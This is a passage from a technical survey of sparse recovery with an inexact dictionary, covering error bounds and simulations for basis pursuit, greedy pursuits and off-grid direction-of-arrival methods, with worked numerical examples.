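An isometry constant cannot be negative, so the right-hand side must be positive, and ε_2K must be below the fourth root of 2 minus 1, about 18.9%. No dictionary with more atoms than measurements reaches that figure, because its atoms cannot all be orthogonal. The usable ceiling is lower, and the sharper condition of Cai and Zhang, δ̂_2K < 1/√2, raises it:

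| δ_2K of the true dictionary | Largest ε_2K, Herman and Strohmer | Largest ε_2K, condition of Cai and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9% | 30.7% |
| 0.1 | 13.4% | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 8.6% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.5% | 10.4% |

Herman and Strohmer also prove that, below the ceiling, E stretches every 2K-sparse vector by less than D does. Any 2K linearly independent columns of D therefore remain linearly independent in D̂, and two different K-sparse codes cannot produce the same signal.

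Basis pursuit may still succeed above the 19% ceiling, but the guarantee no longer applies. The ceiling arises because the theorem bounds the isometry constant of D̂ using that of D. Someone who knew the isometry constant of D̂ directly, for example because D̂ is a well-designed random matrix and the hardware departs from it, would need only δ̂_2K < 0.414. The perturbation would then affect the guarantee only through the tolerance, and there would be no ceiling, although the error bound could be too large to be useful.

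### The simulation

Herman and Strohmer tested the linear growth on Gaussian matrices with 128 rows and 512 columns, scaled so that atoms had unit length on average. They drew a Gaussian error matrix and scaled its spectral norm to 0, 1%, 5% or 10% of the true matrix's. They used whole-matrix norms because the K-column norms are hard to compute. For each K from 1 to 64, they ran 100 trials with new matrices and codes, drawing the codes' nonzero coefficients from a standard normal distribution. There was no additive noise.

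At K = 10, the average relative error ‖x̂ − x‖₂/‖x‖₂ was 0.0097 for a perturbation of 1%, 0.049 for 5% and 0.097 for 10%. The errors were almost exactly proportional to the perturbation and nearly equal to it. Roughly the same proportionality held for K up to about 30.

The authors conclude that the simulation "essentially" confirms the theorem, but it supports only the linear growth. It can't test the theorem's bound, because these matrices are far outside the theorem's conditions. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010) found in *Compressed Sensing* that, for large Gaussian matrices, the best isometry-based guarantee for ℓ₁ minimisation needs at least 317 rows per nonzero coefficient even without noise, or 3,170 rows for K = 10. An analysis based on the geometry of polytopes needs only about six rows per nonzero coefficient in the most favourable case, so most of the gap is due to the isometry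 method.

The formula that Blanchard and colleagues give for the typical eigenvalues of Gaussian submatrices leads to the same conclusion. For 20 columns and 128 rows, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + √(20/128))², or 1.95. A typical submatrix therefore implies that δ₂₀ is at least about 0.95, and the worst submatrix makes it higher. The theorem requires δ₂₀ to be less than 0.414, so linear growth evidently extends well beyond the cases that the proof covers.

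Herman and Strohmer compare basis pursuit with the least-squares oracle, which knows the correct support. The oracle's error bound has the same form, with 1/√(1 − δ_K) in place of C₁, so it also grows in proportion to ε_K even though the oracle knows the support. In the 5% example, the constant is 1.05 for the oracle and 9.06 for basis pursuit.

Tang, Chen and Gu (2013), in *On the Performance Bound of Sparse Estimation with Sensing Matrix Perturbation*, give an exact version for random errors. They assume that the entries of E are independent Gaussian variables with variance σ_e², and that the additive noise has variance σ_n² per measurement. Together, Ex and the additive noise have variance σ_e²‖x‖₂² + σ_n² in each measurement, and the oracle's mean squared error is

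(σ_e²‖x‖₂² + σ_n²) · tr((D̂_SᵀD̂_S)⁻¹)

where D̂_S contains the columns of the working dictionary on the true support. Without additive noise, the root of this expression is proportional to σ_e. For the simulated matrices with K = 10 and a 5% perturbation, it comes to about 1.5% of the length of the code. Basis pursuit had 4.9%, so knowing the support would have reduced the error by about two thirds without changing its linear growth.

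Tang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the mean squared error of estimators that are unbiased near the true code. The size of the disturbance depends on ‖x‖₂, so it could provide extra information about x. For a well-conditioned dictionary, however, using this information can make the error at most a fraction of about 1/K lower than the oracle's, or about 10% with ten active atoms. An estimator can avoid the linear growth only if it is biased or has more information about E.

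### Support errors

The theorem bounds the coefficient error, so it does not guarantee the correct support. Herman and Strohmer remark that the basis pursuit solution will never be strictly sparse. They suggest, but did not test, using it only to find the support and then fitting the coefficients of those atoms by least squares. Finding the support would require discarding small coefficients, which is safe if the error bound is less than half the smallest true coefficient.

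This is demanding for the simulated codes. Each has ten standard normal coefficients, the smallest about 0.12 in size on average, and a length of about 3.1. At a 5% perturbation, the average total error is about 0.15, which is larger than the typical smallest coefficient. Basis pursuit may still have found most of the atoms with small coefficients, since the error is spread over many coefficients, but the reported figures don't show whether it did. The theorem's bound, at half the length of the signal, would be too weak even if all ten coefficients were equal.

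For the simplest case, in which the working matrix is the identity, Tang and colleagues find where confusion between supports starts to raise their lower bound. With strong signals and K equal coefficients, this happens at about σ_e = 1/√K, when the disturbance in each measurement, σ_e‖x‖₂, is as large as a coefficient.

### A bound on size can mislead

Setting the tolerance requires a bound on E. If the tolerance is too small, it may exclude the true code, and the proof no longer works. If it is too large, basis pursuit can shrink the coefficients too much and still satisfy the constraint. In practice, ε_K has to be calculated or estimated, and Herman and Strohmer warn that this needs care.

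Even a correct bound does not distinguish between kinds of error. The triangle inequality is exact when E is a positive multiple of D, so this kind of error does the most damage to the upper isometry bound. If E = 0.5D, the relative perturbation is 50%, far above the ceiling. But D̂ is then 1.5D, and without additive noise an exact-fit basis pursuit returns x/1.5 whenever it would have recovered x with the true dictionary. The support is still correct, and each nonzero coefficient is a third too small in magnitude.

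This change worsens the isometry constant because the constant depends on the overall scale of the matrix. *Smoothed Analysis in Compressed Sensing* (Aigner-Horev, Hefetz and Trushkin, 2025) contrasts the constant with the null space property, which is the exact condition for basis pursuit to recover every K-sparse code from noiseless data. The property requires that, in every nonzero vector the matrix maps to zero, the absolute values of any K entries have a smaller sum than those of the remaining entries. Multiplying the matrix on the left by any invertible matrix preserves this property, because the same vectors are still mapped to zero, but can change the isometry constant a great deal.

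The opposite can happen too. A unitary matrix U preserves lengths, so if D̂ = UD then ‖D̂z‖₂ = ‖Dz‖₂ for every z, and all the isometry constants stay the same even though E = (U − I)D is not zero. Herman and Strohmer use a unitary perturbation to show that their bound on δ̂ can be far too high. (They print the product in the other order, which mixes the atoms with one another and generally does change the constants.)

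The recovered code can change even when the isometry constants do not. Rotating all three atoms of the small example by 10 degrees gives a relative perturbation of 17% and leaves the coherence and isometry constants exactly as before. For the data y = (3, 4), whose true code is (0, 0, 5), an exact-fit basis pursuit with the rotated atoms returns about (1.09, 0, 4.27). This code wrongly includes the first atom, and its error is 26% of the true code's length. The rotated dictionary would work as well as the true one for signals generated from the rotated atoms, but y was generated from the true atoms.

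Random errors can improve a sensing matrix. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that adding a random matrix to an almost arbitrary fixed one gives, with high probability, a matrix that has a noise-tolerant version of the null space property, using a near-minimal number of measurements. The entries of the fixed matrix must stay bounded, and the random part is not a small correction to it. The result assumes that the decoder uses the sum of the two matrices. If the data come from the sum and the decoder uses the fixed matrix, or the reverse, the term Ex remains.

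### Why tones between grid points fare so much worse

Small random errors cause small errors in the code, yet a tone half a bin off the grid spreads over the whole DFT dictionary. The main reason for the difference is the size of E. If a tone moves by β bins, the inner product of the old and new atoms has magnitude close to sin(πβ)/(πβ). The coefficient can absorb any change of phase, which leaves a difference between the atoms of length

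√(2 − 2·sin(πβ)/(πβ)) ≈ πβ/√3 ≈ 1.8β

for small β:

| Shift in bins | Change in the atom |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 45% |
| 0.50 | 85% |

A shift of about a tenth of a bin changes the atom by 19%. If the coefficient could not absorb the phase, a twentieth of a bin would be enough. Half a bin, the worst case on an ordinary grid, is about four and a half times the ceiling. A tone at a random position has about a 21% chance of being within a tenth of a bin of a listed frequency, and four independent tones have a 0.2% chance of all being that close.

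The linear rule still holds for small shifts. DFT atoms are orthonormal, so for a single tone the code error is exactly as large as the change in the atom. A shift of a hundredth of a bin gives an error of 1.8%, the same as a random perturbation of equal size would give.

However, the error from a shifted tone is more concentrated than a random error. When the shift changes the atom by 5%, about 2.8% of the tone's amplitude leaks onto one neighbouring atom. A random error of the same total size, spread over 128 measurements, has an inner product of about 0.4% with a typical atom. An off-grid tone is therefore more likely than a random error with the same ε to produce a visible false atom.

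A finer grid does not make the theorem apply to these signals, because it makes neighbouring atoms too similar. The theorem requires δ_2K to be below 0.414, and for atoms of unit length δ_2K is at least as large as the coherence. A grid five times as fine would keep every tone within a tenth of a bin of an atom, but its coherence is 0.94. Even a grid twice as fine has a coherence above 0.414.

Shifting every frequency in the DFT dictionary by half a bin also multiplies the dictionary on the left by a unitary matrix, since it multiplies each sample by a fixed phase. Both dictionaries are orthonormal, so all their isometry constants are zero. Yet with 64 samples, a signal consisting of one atom from the shifted dictionary is a combination of all 64 atoms in the original.

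## Greedy pursuit with an inexact dictionary

Basis pursuit optimizes the coefficients of all the atoms together, so a small change in one atom usually changes the code only slightly. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects atoms one at a time. A small dictionary error often leaves every selection unchanged, but when two atoms are almost equally correlated with the residual, it can make the method select the wrong one, which is never removed from the support.

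### A wrong first choice

Take three atoms in three dimensions, d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.707). The code (10, 9, 0) gives the signal y = (10, 9, 0). In the working dictionary, the third atom has tilted by 4.8 degrees, to (0.54, 0.54, 0.646), and the other two are correct. With K = 2, orthogonal matching pursuit runs as follows:

| | True dictionary | Working dictionary |
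|---|---|---|
| First inner products | 10, 9, 9.5 | 10, 9, 10.26 |
| First choice | Atom 1 | Atom 3 |
| Residual | (0, 9, 0) | (4.46, 3.46, −6.62) |
| Next inner products | 0, 9, 4.5 | 4.46, 3.46, 0 |
| Second choice | Atom 2 | Atom 1 |
| Code after two steps | (10, 9, 0) | (6.30, 0, 6.86) |
| Length of final residual | 0 | 6.90 |

The signal is zero in its third coordinate, but fitting the tilted atom leaves a residual of −6.62 there that later steps must cancel. After two steps, the support contains one false atom and lacks a true one, and the residual is still half as long as the signal. A third step would add atom 2, and least squares would then return exactly (10, 9, 0), with a zero coefficient on the false atom. The early mistake therefore affects the final result only if the method stops after K atoms.

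The signal does not use the tilted atom, so Ex is zero and the data contain no disturbance. Exact-fit basis pursuit returns the correct code here because the three atoms are independent, so only one code fits the data exactly. The outcomes were reversed in the earlier example with y = (3, 4), where the signal did use the tilted atom. Basis pursuit added a false atom there, while one step of orthogonal matching pursuit found the right support. An atom's error disturbs the data only when the signal uses that atom, but it can make greedy pursuit select the atom by mistake even when the signal does not use it.

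### When the support is certain to be right

Ding, Chen and Gu (2013), in *Perturbation Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, give a condition that rules out both kinds of failure. Let t₀ be the size of the smallest nonzero coefficient, ν the length of the additive noise relative to the clean signal, and ε the relative perturbation ε_K defined earlier. For an exactly K-sparse code, the theorem limits the total disturbance e − Ex to a length of

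ε_h = 1.23·(ε + ν)/(1 − ε)·‖x‖₂

Let δ̂ be the isometry constant of the working dictionary for vectors with K + 1 nonzero entries. If

δ̂ < (1 − 3ε_h/t₀)/(√K + 1)

then orthogonal matching pursuit finds exactly the right support in K steps, and its coefficients satisfy

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ε_h/√(1 − δ̂_K)

If a signal has many small coefficients beyond its K largest, ε_h includes an additional term for the small ones, and the theorem guarantees recovery of the support of the K largest.

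The proof compares the best right atom with the best wrong one at every step. Suppose that K′ right atoms are still missing. What is left of the signal is made up of these atoms, so at least one of them must have an inner product with it of roughly 1/√K′ times its length. A wrong atom's inner product is at most δ̂ times that length, plus the disturbance's contribution. The requirement on the dictionary is strictest at the first step, when K′ = K, which produces the √K + 1 in the condition. The limit on the disturbance is strictest at the last step, because the only atom left may be the one with coefficient t₀, and this produces the factor 3.

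An isometry constant cannot be negative, so the condition requires t₀ > 3ε_h. Consider a 5% perturbation with no additive noise and K equal coefficients. The length of the code is then √K·t₀, and the requirement becomes

3 × 1.23 × (0.05/0.95) × √K < 1

This gives √K < 5.15, or at most 26 active atoms, even if the working atoms are orthonormal. With a 1% perturbation the limit is 719 atoms, and with 10% it is five. Well before the limit, the theorem demands a nearly orthonormal dictionary:

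| Active atoms K | Largest δ̂, no perturbation | 1% perturbation | 5% perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 26 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

Unequal coefficients make the requirement on t₀ much harder to meet. Herman and Strohmer's simulation used ten standard normal coefficients, which typically have a Euclidean norm of 3.1 and a smallest magnitude of about 0.12. For such a code, again with orthonormal atoms, the theorem allows a perturbation of only about 1%.

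The limit of 26 comes from the proof, not the algorithm. With orthonormal working atoms, orthogonal matching pursuit selects the K atoms with the largest |xᵢ + wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the inner product of the disturbance with atom i. It can make a mistake only if the magnitudes of wᵢ for one correct and one incorrect atom add up to at least t₀, which cannot happen when t₀ exceeds √2 times the length of the disturbance. This direct argument allows 180 equal coefficients at a 5% perturbation.

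When the theorem applies, the error for ten equal coefficients and a 5% perturbation is at most 6.8% of the length of the code. Once the support is right, only a least-squares fit remains, so this is the error of an oracle that knows the support in advance. But Ding and colleagues note that a Gaussian matrix needs on the order of K² log(n/K) rows, or measurements, for δ̂ to be below 1/(√K + 1), whereas the isometry conditions for basis pursuit need a number proportional to K, up to a logarithmic factor.

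### Equal and decaying coefficients

Ding and colleagues limit how much a better proof could improve the condition by giving an example in which the algorithm fails. The true atoms are orthonormal, and the signal uses K of them with equal coefficients t₀. The working dictionary tilts one unused atom by an angle θ, equally towards all K active ones. Its inner product with each active atom is only sin θ/√K, but these add up to an inner product of √K·sin θ·t₀ with the signal. The algorithm therefore selects the tilted atom first when sin θ exceeds 1/√K, which takes a tilt of about 18 degrees when K = 10 and less than 6 degrees when K = 100. In the second case, the tilted atom's inner product with each active atom is just 0.01, so comparing atoms in pairs would not reveal the problem.

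The isometry constant of this working dictionary is sin θ, so failure starts when sin θ reaches 1/√K, while the theorem guarantees success below 1/(√K + 1). For K = 10, the two thresholds are 0.32 and 0.24, and their ratio approaches 1 as K grows. The factor 3 is less exact, because in a version of the example with a disturbance, the theorem's threshold falls about three times as fast as the example's for large K as the disturbance increases.

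Ding and colleagues call the condition "rather tight". They also check that the disturbance can be as large as ε_h allows, using the error E = −εD. But this error only rescales the dictionary, so it doesn't change which atoms the pursuit selects. The two halves of the theorem are nearly tight for different errors, and the condition may still be far too strict for any one error.

The failing example depends on equal coefficients, which let the tilted atom collect a small contribution from each of many atoms. If one coefficient dominates, its atom stands out. Ding and colleagues show that if each coefficient is at least α times the next, K in the isometry condition can be replaced by a smaller number, always below (α + 1)/(α − 1). When each coefficient is twice the next, this number is below 3, and without any disturbance δ̂ < 0.366 is enough for any number of active atoms. With steep enough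 decay (a ratio of about 1.6 at δ̂ = 0.1), the method also picks the atoms in order of coefficient size, largest first, so stopping early still gives the largest components.

Decay relaxes the requirement on the isometry constant but makes the requirement t₀ > 3ε_h harder to satisfy, because ε_h grows with the size of the whole signal while t₀ is the magnitude of its smallest nonzero coefficient. The second requirement allows a perturbation of up to 10.8% for five equal coefficients, but only 1.4% for the coefficients 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A slightly wrong dictionary is therefore unlikely to affect the first few choices for a rapidly decaying signal, but the error left by those choices may hide the smallest coefficients.

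### Methods that can drop an atom

Compressive sampling matching pursuit, or CoSaMP, can reverse a wrong choice. It holds K atoms at a time and repeats three steps:

1. Add the 2K atoms that have the largest inner products with the residual.
2. Fit all of the atoms now in the set, at most 3K, by least squares.
3. Keep the K atoms with the largest coefficients and update the residual.

In the three-atom example, the first round takes in every atom, fits (10, 9, 0) and discards the false one.

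Herman and Needell (2010), in *Mixed Operators in Compressed Sensing*, extended the analysis of basis pursuit with a wrong matrix to this method. For a K-sparse code they prove that

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C·(‖E‖₍K₎·‖Dx‖₂ + ‖e‖₂)

provided that

δ_4K ≤ 1.1/(1 + ε_4K)² − 1

The error is again linear in the perturbation. The condition cannot hold once ε_4K exceeds √1.1 − 1, or about 4.9%, because its right-hand side is then negative. The corresponding limit for basis pursuit is 18.9%.

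One of Herman and Needell's motivating applications is not far below this ceiling. In compressed screening for genetic disorders, the sensing matrix describes how a laboratory combines DNA samples, and human error in pipetting gives the matrix an error with a standard deviation of about 3%, a figure they got from a personal communication. This per-entry figure does not necessarily mean that ε_4K is 3%, since ε_4K is a ratio of matrix norms. If ε_4K were 3%, the CoSaMP theorem would require δ_4K to be at most 0.037, while the basis pursuit theorem would allow a δ_2K of up to 0.33. The paper reports no recovery test on such data.

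The ceilings differ because the two proofs apply different earlier guarantees to D̂. The guarantee for CoSaMP required an isometry constant of at most 0.1, and the one for basis pursuit required less than 0.414. If the earlier guarantee allows a constant c, the isometry bound for a perturbed matrix gives a ceiling of √(1 + c) − 1. A guarantee that allows a larger c therefore raises the ceiling without any change to the algorithm.

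Chen and Gu (2013), in *Oracle-order Recovery Performance of Greedy Pursuits with Replacement against General Perturbations*, obtained a larger c for CoSaMP by keeping track of the constants in the original proof. They also treated two related methods. Subspace pursuit adds K atoms per round instead of 2K, and iterative hard thresholding corrects the whole code by a gradient step and then keeps the K largest entries. Converting all of these conditions in the same way gives:

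| Method and source of condition | Condition on the working dictionary | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| CoSaMP, Herman and Needell | δ̂_4K ≤ 0.1 | 4.9% |
| CoSaMP, Chen and Gu | δ̂_4K ≤ 0.171 | 8.2% |
| Subspace pursuit, Chen and Gu | δ̂_3K ≤ 0.206 | 9.8% |
| Iterative hard thresholding, Chen and Gu | δ̂_3K ≤ 0.353 | 16.3% |
| Basis pursuit, Herman and Strohmer | δ̂_2K < 0.414 | 18.9% |

The conditions concern different numbers of columns, and all are sufficient but not necessary, so the rows do not rank the algorithms.

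Chen and Gu ran simulations using Gaussian matrices with 512 rows and 2,048 columns, codes with 5, 10 or 15 active atoms, and perturbations from zero to 10% in steps of half a percentage point, with 1,000 trials for each setting. Without additive noise, the average error of all three methods grew almost linearly over the whole range, with no abrupt change at 5%. CoSaMP had the largest errors and the oracle the smallest. The CoSaMP theorem doesn't cover these matrices even without perturbation, because with five active atoms, a typical submatrix of 20 columns already implies an isometry constant of at least 0.43.

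The only reported breakdown is for iterative hard thresholding, at about 20 active atoms. It occurred at that number with 5% errors in both the matrix and the data, and in a separate experiment with 1% errors. This suggests that the number of active atoms caused the breakdown, rather than the size of the dictionary error.

All three methods need K as an input, and dictionary error affects the best K. In the experiment with 1% errors, the coefficients fell off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, without ever reaching zero. CoSaMP and subspace pursuit did best with K at about 22. The coefficients beyond the 22nd have a combined length of about 1% of the code's, similar to the perturbation. A larger K made the result worse because the methods were then estimating coefficients smaller than the error in the data.

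### Rotating the selected atoms

The methods described so far keep the working dictionary fixed. *Perturbed Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Teke, Gurbuz and Arikan, 2013) presents a method that adjusts it. The method selects atoms the same way as orthogonal matching pursuit, but after each least-squares fit it rotates every selected atom towards the residual (or away from it, if the coefficient is negative) and fits again. It stops when the new residual is below a tolerance.

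Let c₁, …, c_k be the fitted coefficients and r the residual. If all the selected atoms rotate by the same angle θ, the residual disappears when

tan θ = ‖r‖₂/(|c₁| + … + |c_k|)

In the example with y = (3, 4), which is a best case, the working atom (0.8, 0.6) gets a coefficient of 4.8 and leaves a residual of length 1.4, so tan θ = 1.4/4.8 and θ is 16.3 degrees. Rotating the atom by this angle gives the true atom, (0.6, 0.8), and the new coefficient is exactly 5.

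Without a limit on the angle, rotation could make almost any set of atoms fit. Teke and colleagues therefore limit each atom's rotation to half the angle to its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, so that two atoms cannot rotate into each other, and they let the user set a smaller limit. In the three-atom example at the start of this section, the method chooses the same two atoms as before, 3 and 1. A rotation of 27.7 degrees then removes the residual completely, and the neighbour rule allows up to 28.7 degrees, so with that rule alone the method would stop with a perfect fit and the wrong support. With a user-set limit of 5 degrees, close to the real tilt, the residual stays large and the method goes on to add the missing atom. Teke and colleagues point out that rotation reduces the residual even when none of the selected atoms is correct.

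Their tests concern timing jitter, where a converter samples a sum of sinusoids at slightly wrong moments but the dictionary assumes the nominal ones. In one trial with 25 active atoms, the perturbed method recovered the code correctly, while ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit returned 167 atoms. Over many trials, the perturbed method also had much smaller coefficient errors than basis pursuit, CoSaMP and sparse total least squares, a method that estimates E together with the code. Sparse total least squares found the right number of atoms when the true number was small, but too many when it was larger.

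Two features of the tests favour the new method. It received an angle limit for each atom, calculated from the known variance of the jitter. Also, every method ran until its residual was as small as additive noise alone would leave, and methods with fixed atoms can reach that level only by adding false atoms to fit Ex. With a looser tolerance, orthogonal matching pursuit would have stopped long before 167 atoms, although its coefficients would still have been wrong. All the methods had acceptable errors when additive noise was larger than the disturbance from jitter, and the advantage of rotation appeared when jitter dominated.

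Rotation does not enlarge the range of problems in which greedy selection works. When Teke and colleagues varied the number of active atoms and measurements, the perturbed and ordinary methods began to fail at about the same values, as expected, since both use the same selection rule. Within the working range, the perturbed method gave better coefficients and more reliable supports. A finer frequency grid did not give orthogonal matching pursuit the same benefit. Its error fell at first and then levelled off as the grid became up to about 1,000 times denser, while the perturbed method returned the correct ten atoms at every density.

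### Excluding neighbours on a very fine grid

On a very fine frequency grid, where neighbouring atoms are almost identical, greedy methods tend to select several atoms for one source. The problem is especially bad for CoSaMP, because the 2K atoms with the largest inner products may all be neighbours of the strongest tone. Fannjiang and Liao report that CoSaMP and subspace pursuit fail "catastrophically" on such grids unless something keeps the selected atoms apart.

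Their remedy is band exclusion. The coherence band of an atom is the set of atoms whose inner product with it exceeds a threshold η. After selecting an atom, the algorithm excludes its band, and the bands of every atom in that band, from later selections. It excludes both because the selected atom may be one band away from the true source, and the source's other neighbours may be up to another band further on.

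The resulting guarantee does not depend on how fine the grid is. Let x_max and x_min be the largest and smallest coefficients in size. If the sources are about three Rayleigh lengths apart (one Rayleigh length is one DFT bin here) and

η(5K − 4)·x_max/x_min + 5‖e‖₂/(2x_min) < 1

then every selected atom lies in the coherence band of a different true source. In the usual coherence condition, the largest inner product in the dictionary appears where η does here, and on a fine grid that product is close to 1. The theorem promises approximate locations instead of an exact support, which is the sensible aim when hundreds of atoms are nearly the same. But it is still demanding. Ten sources of equal strength need η < 0.022, whereas the experiments used η = 0.3.

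The method is weakest when the dynamic range, x_max/x_min, is large. If the atom selected for a strong source is a tenth of a bin off, about 18% of that source's amplitude stays in the residual and can hide a weaker source. Fannjiang and Liao therefore add local optimisation. After each selection, the algorithm goes through the chosen atoms one at a time, tries every atom in the same coherence band, and keeps the one that gives the smallest residual.

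Fannjiang and Liao (2011), in *Mismatch and resolution in compressive imaging*, tested orthogonal matching pursuit with band exclusion and local optimisation, using 100 measurements, 1% noise and a grid 20 times as fine as the ordinary one. The ten sources were at least three Rayleigh lengths apart, and a trial succeeded if every estimate was within one Rayleigh length of its source. Orthogonal matching pursuit alone succeeded only when the sources were about equally strong. Band exclusion raised the dynamic range to about 5, and adding local optimisation raised it to 120. In the longer paper, local optimisation without band exclusion did almost as well, so most of the improvement comes from correcting the positions. *Compressive Sensing Theory for Optical Systems Described by a Continuous Model* (2015) reports that applying a similar correction to the output of basis pursuit drastically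 reduces its errors.

Without noise, the combined method handled dynamic ranges of up to 10¹⁴. This is possible only if the sources lie exactly on the fine grid, since even a tiny gridding error in the strongest source would hide a source 10¹⁴ times weaker. A separate test measured the effect of gridding error, using sources at random positions, a dynamic range of 10 and 5% noise. On a grid five times as fine as the ordinary one, the estimated locations were too inaccurate to count as a success, even with both techniques. The nearest atom on that grid can be a tenth of a bin away from a strong source, and the error this leaves is larger than a source ten times weaker.

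Neither technique separates sources that are very close together. In noiseless tests with ten equally spaced sources of equal strength, all the algorithms that Fannjiang and Liao tried needed a spacing of about 1.5 to 1.7 Rayleigh lengths to locate the sources precisely. Below one Rayleigh length, none of them recovered the sources well, yet the residuals shrank towards zero as the spacing decreased. Different sparse codes then fit the same data almost equally well, so a good fit no longer shows that the locations are right.

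## Direction finding with sources between grid angles

An array of antennas can find the direction of a radio source because the wave reaches the antennas at slightly different times. A dictionary for this problem contains a grid of possible directions, but real sources usually lie between them. The methods in this section keep the grid and also estimate how far each source is from the nearest grid direction. *Sparse Methods for Direction-of-Arrival Estimation* calls them off-grid methods. They work for antennas in any arrangement, whereas methods with no grid typically need the antennas to be in a line.

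### How the response depends on the angle

Suppose m antennas stand in a line, half a wavelength apart, and a distant source sends a wave of one frequency. Let u be the cosine of the angle between the line and the direction of the source. The wave's phase changes by πu from each antenna to the next. Measured from the middle of the array, the response of antenna l is

a_l(u) = e^(iπ(l − (m+1)/2)u)/√m

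The atom for direction u is the vector a(u), which engineers call a steering vector. It has the same form as a sampled tone, so finding directions from one set of simultaneous readings is the same problem as finding frequencies in a short recording. The dictionary contains the atoms for n values of u between −1 and 1, spaced 2/n apart.

With 30 antennas and 90 listed directions, neighbouring directions are about 1.3 degrees apart for sources roughly perpendicular to the line of antennas. This spacing is a third of a DFT bin, so a source is at most a sixth of a bin from the nearest listed direction. A method that can only return listed directions has a root-mean-square error of at least 0.37 degrees there, even if it always returns the nearest one.

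For a source at u whose nearest grid direction is g, the error in the atom is a(g) − a(u). The function a is known, so the only unknown is the offset u − g, which is at most 1/n in size.

### The first-order correction

Yang and colleagues expand the true atom around the listed direction:

a(u) = a(g) + (u − g)·a′(g) + R

The remainder R is of second order in the offset. The derivative a′(g) has length κ = (π/2)√((m² − 1)/3), whatever the direction. Let A be the working dictionary D̂, let B contain the derivative of each atom divided by κ, and let β_i be κ times the offset at atom i. Without R, the model becomes

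y = (A + B·diag(β))x + e, with |β_i| ≤ r = κ/n

The dictionary error is now E = −B·diag(β). For 30 antennas and 90 directions, κ is 27.2 and r is 0.30.

The table shows the error in the atom for one source of unit strength, before the correction and after it with the exact offset:

| Offset, as a fraction of the grid step | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 30% | 6.1% |
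| 1/4 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 1/20 | 3.0% | 0.06% |

The error is close to |β| before correction and 0.67β² after it, so halving the offset halves the uncorrected error and quarters the corrected one. For the source midway between two directions, a decoder that also adjusts the coefficient can reduce the misfit from 6.1% to about 4%, but it then underestimates the source's strength by about 4%.

### A guarantee that uses the structure

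Yang and colleagues modify basis pursuit by minimising ‖x‖₁ over both the code x and the offsets β, subject to |β_i| ≤ r and

‖y − (A + B·diag(β))x‖₂ ≤ ε

The condition uses δ̄, the restricted isometry constant of the combined dictionary [A, B], taken only over vectors that use at most 2K pairs of an atom and its own derivative. If δ̄ is below 1, two different explanations cannot produce the same signal, as with ordinary sparse codes, so noiseless data determine both the code and the offsets of its active atoms.

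For the modified basis pursuit, the theorem requires slightly more. If

δ̄ < 1/(1 + √(2(1 + r²)))

then ‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ Cε, where

C = 4√(1 + δ̄) / (1 − (1 + √(2(1 + r²)))·δ̄)

The dictionary error affects this bound only through C. With δ̄ = 0.2, C is 8.5 for r = 0.1 and 11 for r = 1, and the guarantee holds for r below √7, about 2.6. It guarantees exact recovery when ε is zero and the model holds exactly. The unstructured bound fails above a 19% perturbation and allows an error proportional to E even without noise.

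In direction finding the model does not hold exactly, so ε must cover the remainder R. For two sources of unit strength, 30 antennas and 90 directions, this requires ε = 0.12. Even if δ̄ were 0.2, the error bound would be about 75% of the code's norm. A finer grid reduces ε in proportion to the square of the step, but it also raises the coherence and therefore δ̄. Neighbouring columns on this grid already have an inner product of 0.83, so δ̄ is at least 0.83, whereas the theorem holds only for δ̄ below 0.40.

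Yang and colleagues calculated that, for 90 grid directions and two sources, the condition holds with at least 145 antennas. But a longer array is more sensitive to direction. With 145 antennas, half a grid step is 0.8 of a DFT bin, and the linear correction no longer helps for a source midway between two grid directions. It raises the error in that source's atom from 124% to 126%. The theorem does not support the linear model in the cases where that model is most useful, so the evidence there comes from simulation.

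In their main direction-finding test, Yang and colleagues used 30 antennas, a grid of 90 directions and two sources between 5.1 and 7.7 degrees apart, with no additive noise. In all 1,000 trials, both estimates were within half a grid step of the truth, and most were much closer. A method restricted to grid directions would need at least 360 of them for comparable accuracy. In the paper's example, basis pursuit on such a grid put two atoms around each source.

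They also tested random matrices A and B, which suit the theorem better, with 200 atoms, ten of them active, and r = 0.1. Basis pursuit needed about 55 measurements to reduce the average code error to 0.05 at a noise level of 0.2 when it was given the offsets, and 65 when it had to estimate them. Ordinary basis pursuit, which does not account for the offsets, did not reach that error with any number of measurements they tried.

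### A second code for the offsets

The modified basis pursuit is not convex, because β multiplies x. Tan, Yang and Nehorai (2013), in *Joint Sparse Recovery Method for Compressed Sensing with Structured Dictionary Mismatches*, avoid the product by treating p_i = β_i·x_i as an unknown in its own right. The model is then y = Ax + Bp + e, which is linear in both codes. Since p can be nonzero only where x is, they minimise

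½‖y − Ax − Bp‖₂² + λ·Σ√(x_i² + p_i²)

This problem is convex. Each square root is zero only if both members of a pair are zero, so the penalty favours codes with few active pairs. Once an atom is active, a small offset adds little to the penalty. At β = 0.3, the increase is 4%. Penalising |x_i| and |p_i| separately would raise the increase to 30% and would not use their shared support. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the separate version needed 95 measurements, while their own method needed 65.

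The convex problem no longer requires |p_i| ≤ r|x_i|, so it can return an offset of more than half a grid step, or a derivative without its atom, which does not correspond to any single source. Tan and colleagues can add the limit and keep the problem convex only when the code is nonnegative. This includes the important case of methods that work from the covariance of many readings, because they estimate the power of each source, which is never negative.

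Their guarantee requires the isometry constant over 2K pairs to be below 0.19, which is stricter than the 0.40 that Yang and colleagues need at r = 0.3, but it applies to a solution that standard software can find. The weaker condition applies to the global minimum of a non-convex problem, or to any point that satisfies the constraints and whose absolute coefficients sum to no more than the true code's. Checking that sum requires knowing the true code. Yang and colleagues checked it in more than 3,700 simulated trials, and their solver's output passed every time.

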